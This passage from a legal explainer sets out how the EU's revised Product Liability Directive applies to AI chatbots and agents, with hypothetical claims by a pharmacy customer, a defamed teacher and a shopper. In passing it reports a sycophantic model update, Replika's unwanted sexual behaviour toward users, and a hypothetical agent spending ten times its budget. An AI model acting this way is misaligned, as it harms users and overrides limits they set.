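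European courts might adopt the distinction an American judge drew in the Character.AI case between an app's design and the ideas in its conversations. It would then be easier to sue over a missing age check than over a wrong answer. A claimant would also have a stronger case if the assistant had given the same kind of false answer in hundreds of chats, after complaints, than if it had given only one, because repetition looks like a fault in the software rather than bad information.

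### Who has to pay

An injured person can sue several kinds of company:

- the manufacturer, which includes a business that puts its own name on a product someone else made;
- the maker of a defective component, such as the language model inside another company's chatbot;
- if the manufacturer or component maker is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative, or, if there is neither, the company that stores and ships the product;
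- anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others.

A shop has to pay only if nobody can identify such a company in the EU and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request. The same rule applies to online marketplaces that give an average consumer the impression that they are the seller. If instructions from an AI toy such as the Kumma bear led a child in Germany to burn himself, his parents could claim from an importer in the EU instead of pursuing FoloToy in Singapore. A shop that sold an anonymous plush toy like the one the BBC tested would have to trace its supplier or pay.

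When several companies are liable, the injured person can demand the full amount from any of them. No contract can reduce what they owe that person, so OpenAI's $100 limit for free accounts would not apply. Operators do not get this protection, so the caps in their contracts with developers can still apply. If the liable company is bankrupt, the directive lets member states compensate victims through a special scheme but does not require this.

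### Updates and known faults

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence for software and updates within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. A developer could therefore be liable if an update like the sycophantic one of April 2025 injured someone.

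The defence also fails if the defect is a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety". This rule is especially relevant to repeated failures because it could make a developer liable for leaving a known danger in place. But the recitals discuss missing updates mainly as a cybersecurity problem and say that the directive does not require companies to provide updates. A developer may therefore dispute whether the rule covers dangerous advice.

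Companies can also use the "development risk defence", which protects them if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while they controlled the product. It is hard to sustain once a dozen users have reported the same dangerous answer. According to Reed Smith, Finland excludes the defence altogether, while Germany keeps it for most products.

A safer new version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so developers have less reason to fear that a repair will count as an admission.

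### What an injured person has to prove

The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including how children behave. A warning cannot make an unsafe product safe, so OpenAI's reminders that ChatGPT makes mistakes would protect the company less than they did in Mark Walters's defamation suit.

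A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. The company may have to compile it from its records and present it in a form the claimant can understand. DIHK, which represents German chambers of commerce, objected that companies could lose valuable secrets unless Germany introduced a confidential procedure for examining them. The directive allows courts to restrict access to documents and hearings, so the risk depends partly on how each country uses that power.

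The court must presume a defect in three situations: the company fails to disclose the evidence, the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. Where technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity and say that the claimant need not explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

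Claimants have three years to sue after they learn, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to sue generally expires ten years after the product went on sale, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

### Which losses count

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes, including medical costs and lost income |
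| Psychological harm | Only if it is medically recognised damage to health |
| Damaged property | Yes, except the defective product itself and things used only for work |
| Deleted or corrupted data | Yes, unless the person uses the data for work or can restore them for free |
| Pain and suffering | Only if it results from damage listed above and national law allows compensation |
| Purely financial loss | No |
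| Damage to reputation | No |
| Leaked data, invasion of privacy or discrimination | No, but other laws may apply |

The new law compensates psychological harm only if it affects the victim's general health and could require treatment. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of unwanted sexual behaviour by the companion chatbot Replika, argues that the law could make Replika's developer, Luka, liable. Users could claim for illness caused by the chatbot, but not for disgust or fear alone.

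Only people can claim, not companies. Wolf River Electric would therefore have no claim even if the directive covered lost business.

### A pharmacy customer with damaged kidneys

Suppose the pharmacy from the first section is in Germany and launches its chatbot in January 2027. Over two months, a customer asks it four times whether she can keep taking ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. Each time it says yes, and she ends up in hospital with kidney damage. Six other customers had already reported similar answers.

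She can sue the pharmacy if the chatbot carries its name, and the developer if the model was defective. If the error came from the pharmacy's outdated leaflet, the developer can argue that the pharmacy's design was to blame.

She would use hospital records to prove the damage and her saved chats to show the advice. She could ask the court to make the pharmacy disclose the six complaints, to show that her case was not an isolated accident. Kidney damage is a known risk of this combination of medicines, so the court might presume that the advice caused the damage. The companies could reply that she had another illness, or that she ignored the warning in the ibuprofen packet. If she was partly at fault, the court could reduce her compensation.

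If she wins, she can recover her treatment costs and lost wages, and German law also allows damages for pain and suffering. The directive does not entitle her to a court order to have the chatbot repaired, and customers who received the same advice but stayed well get no compensation.

If the court follows the Krone ruling, her product claim fails. She would then have to prove carelessness or a breach of contract under national law. The six complaints would be good evidence against the pharmacy, but the developer may never have received them.

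### A teacher accused of theft

Suppose an assistant tells several parents that a music teacher has a conviction for theft. Some of them cancel their children's lessons, which costs her €9,000. She develops depression, pays €2,000 for treatment and loses another €4,000 while she is too ill to work.

She could sue the assistant's developer or operator under the directive for at most €6,000 of her €15,000 in financial losses, because only the treatment and the lost work result from an injury. She would need a medical diagnosis and proof that the accusation caused her depression. She would also have to persuade the court that a false accusation is a safety defect and not just information. A teacher who lost the same pupils but stayed well would have no claim under the directive.

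The directive leaves other rights intact. Under the GDPR, she could claim for lost income and distress if she proved that the company had broken data protection law and that this caused her losses. She may also have a claim in defamation. For either claim she would need to know who saw the answer, and parents who cancel lessons may not explain why. Any pupils who never enrolled because of the accusation would be almost impossible to count.

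### An agent that buys the wrong thing

A man asks his AI agent to buy a coffee grinder for up to €90, and it orders a €900 espresso machine. He has lost only money, so he cannot claim under the directive. He could have claimed if the agent had instead permanently deleted his family photographs.

His best remedy is against the shop. An agent is not a legal person, so a court would probably treat its order as his own. But EU consumer law lets him cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. He would get his €900 back, though he might have to pay the return postage. This right does not cover flights, hotel bookings for fixed dates or goods made to order. For those, he would have to rely on the seller's terms or on national rules about mistakes. German law, for example, sometimes lets a person undo a mistaken order but makes them compensate a seller who relied on it.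 It is unsettled whether an agent's error counts as its user's mistake.

His bank must refund a payment he did not authorise. But he gave the agent access to his card and permission to shop, so the bank could argue that he authorised the payment. A €90 limit set on the card would protect him better than one typed into the chat, because the bank could enforce it.

He could also claim against the company that supplies the agent. If a digital service does not do what the contract promised, EU rules entitle consumers to have it repaired, get a lower price or, for serious faults, end the contract. Compensation for the purchase depends on national law. He would need his original instruction and the agent's log to prove the error. The supplier might cite terms like OpenAI's, which require users to supervise their agents, although a court can strike down unfair terms in consumer contracts. If he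 had bought a non-refundable flight and none of these claims succeeded, he would bear the whole loss.

### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for people who sue over a company's fault. It could have helped with losses that product law excludes. EUbusiness gives the example of someone who fails a job interview because of discriminatory recruitment software.

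According to *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a claimant would have had to prove that the company had broken a relevant law, that its negligence had probably influenced the AI's output, and that the output had caused the damage. The court would then have presumed that the company's fault caused the output.

The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the Parliament and the member states' governments, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports. Opponents argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules were still untested, and that another law would add costs before anyone knew whether it was needed. Axel Voss, who had led the Parliament's work on the proposal, objected that victims and smaller companies would now face different fault rules in each country. *AI-induced sexual harassment* had expected the proposal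 to fill gaps in product law, particularly where a company failed to control a chatbot despite users' reports.

The proposal would probably have helped the music teacher only a little. She would still have had to prove that the developer had broken a legal duty, and *Manipulation and the AI Act* expresses doubt that users could easily prove negligence when they cannot see how a chatbot works. The proposal's rules on disclosing evidence applied only to high-risk AI systems, and most general assistants are not high-risk. Contract law would still have been the simpler route for the man with the espresso machine.

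### Proposals in the United States and Britain

In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, let injured people and state attorneys general sue in federal court, and prevent developers from using their terms to escape liability. As introduced, the bill covers financial and reputational harm, so it would offer both the teacher and the man with the espresso machine more than the EU directive does. It does not appear to have become law by December 2026.

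American courts already recognise three kinds of product defect, in manufacturing, design and warnings (*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, 2025). An agent that can spend ten times its budget without asking for confirmation could have a design defect. But without a statute, a claimant must first persuade the court that software is a product and that product liability covers the loss.

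Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity and does not mention software. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, began reviewing the Act in 2025, including its treatment of AI. The main argument for including chatbots is that an injured person's rights should not depend on whether the fault was in wiring or code. The arguments against are that strict liability could make insurance expensive for small developers and that careless companies can already be liable for negligence.

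Northern Ireland is outside the EU but must implement the directive by 9 December, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. The same chatbot could therefore count as a product under liability law in Northern Ireland but not in England.
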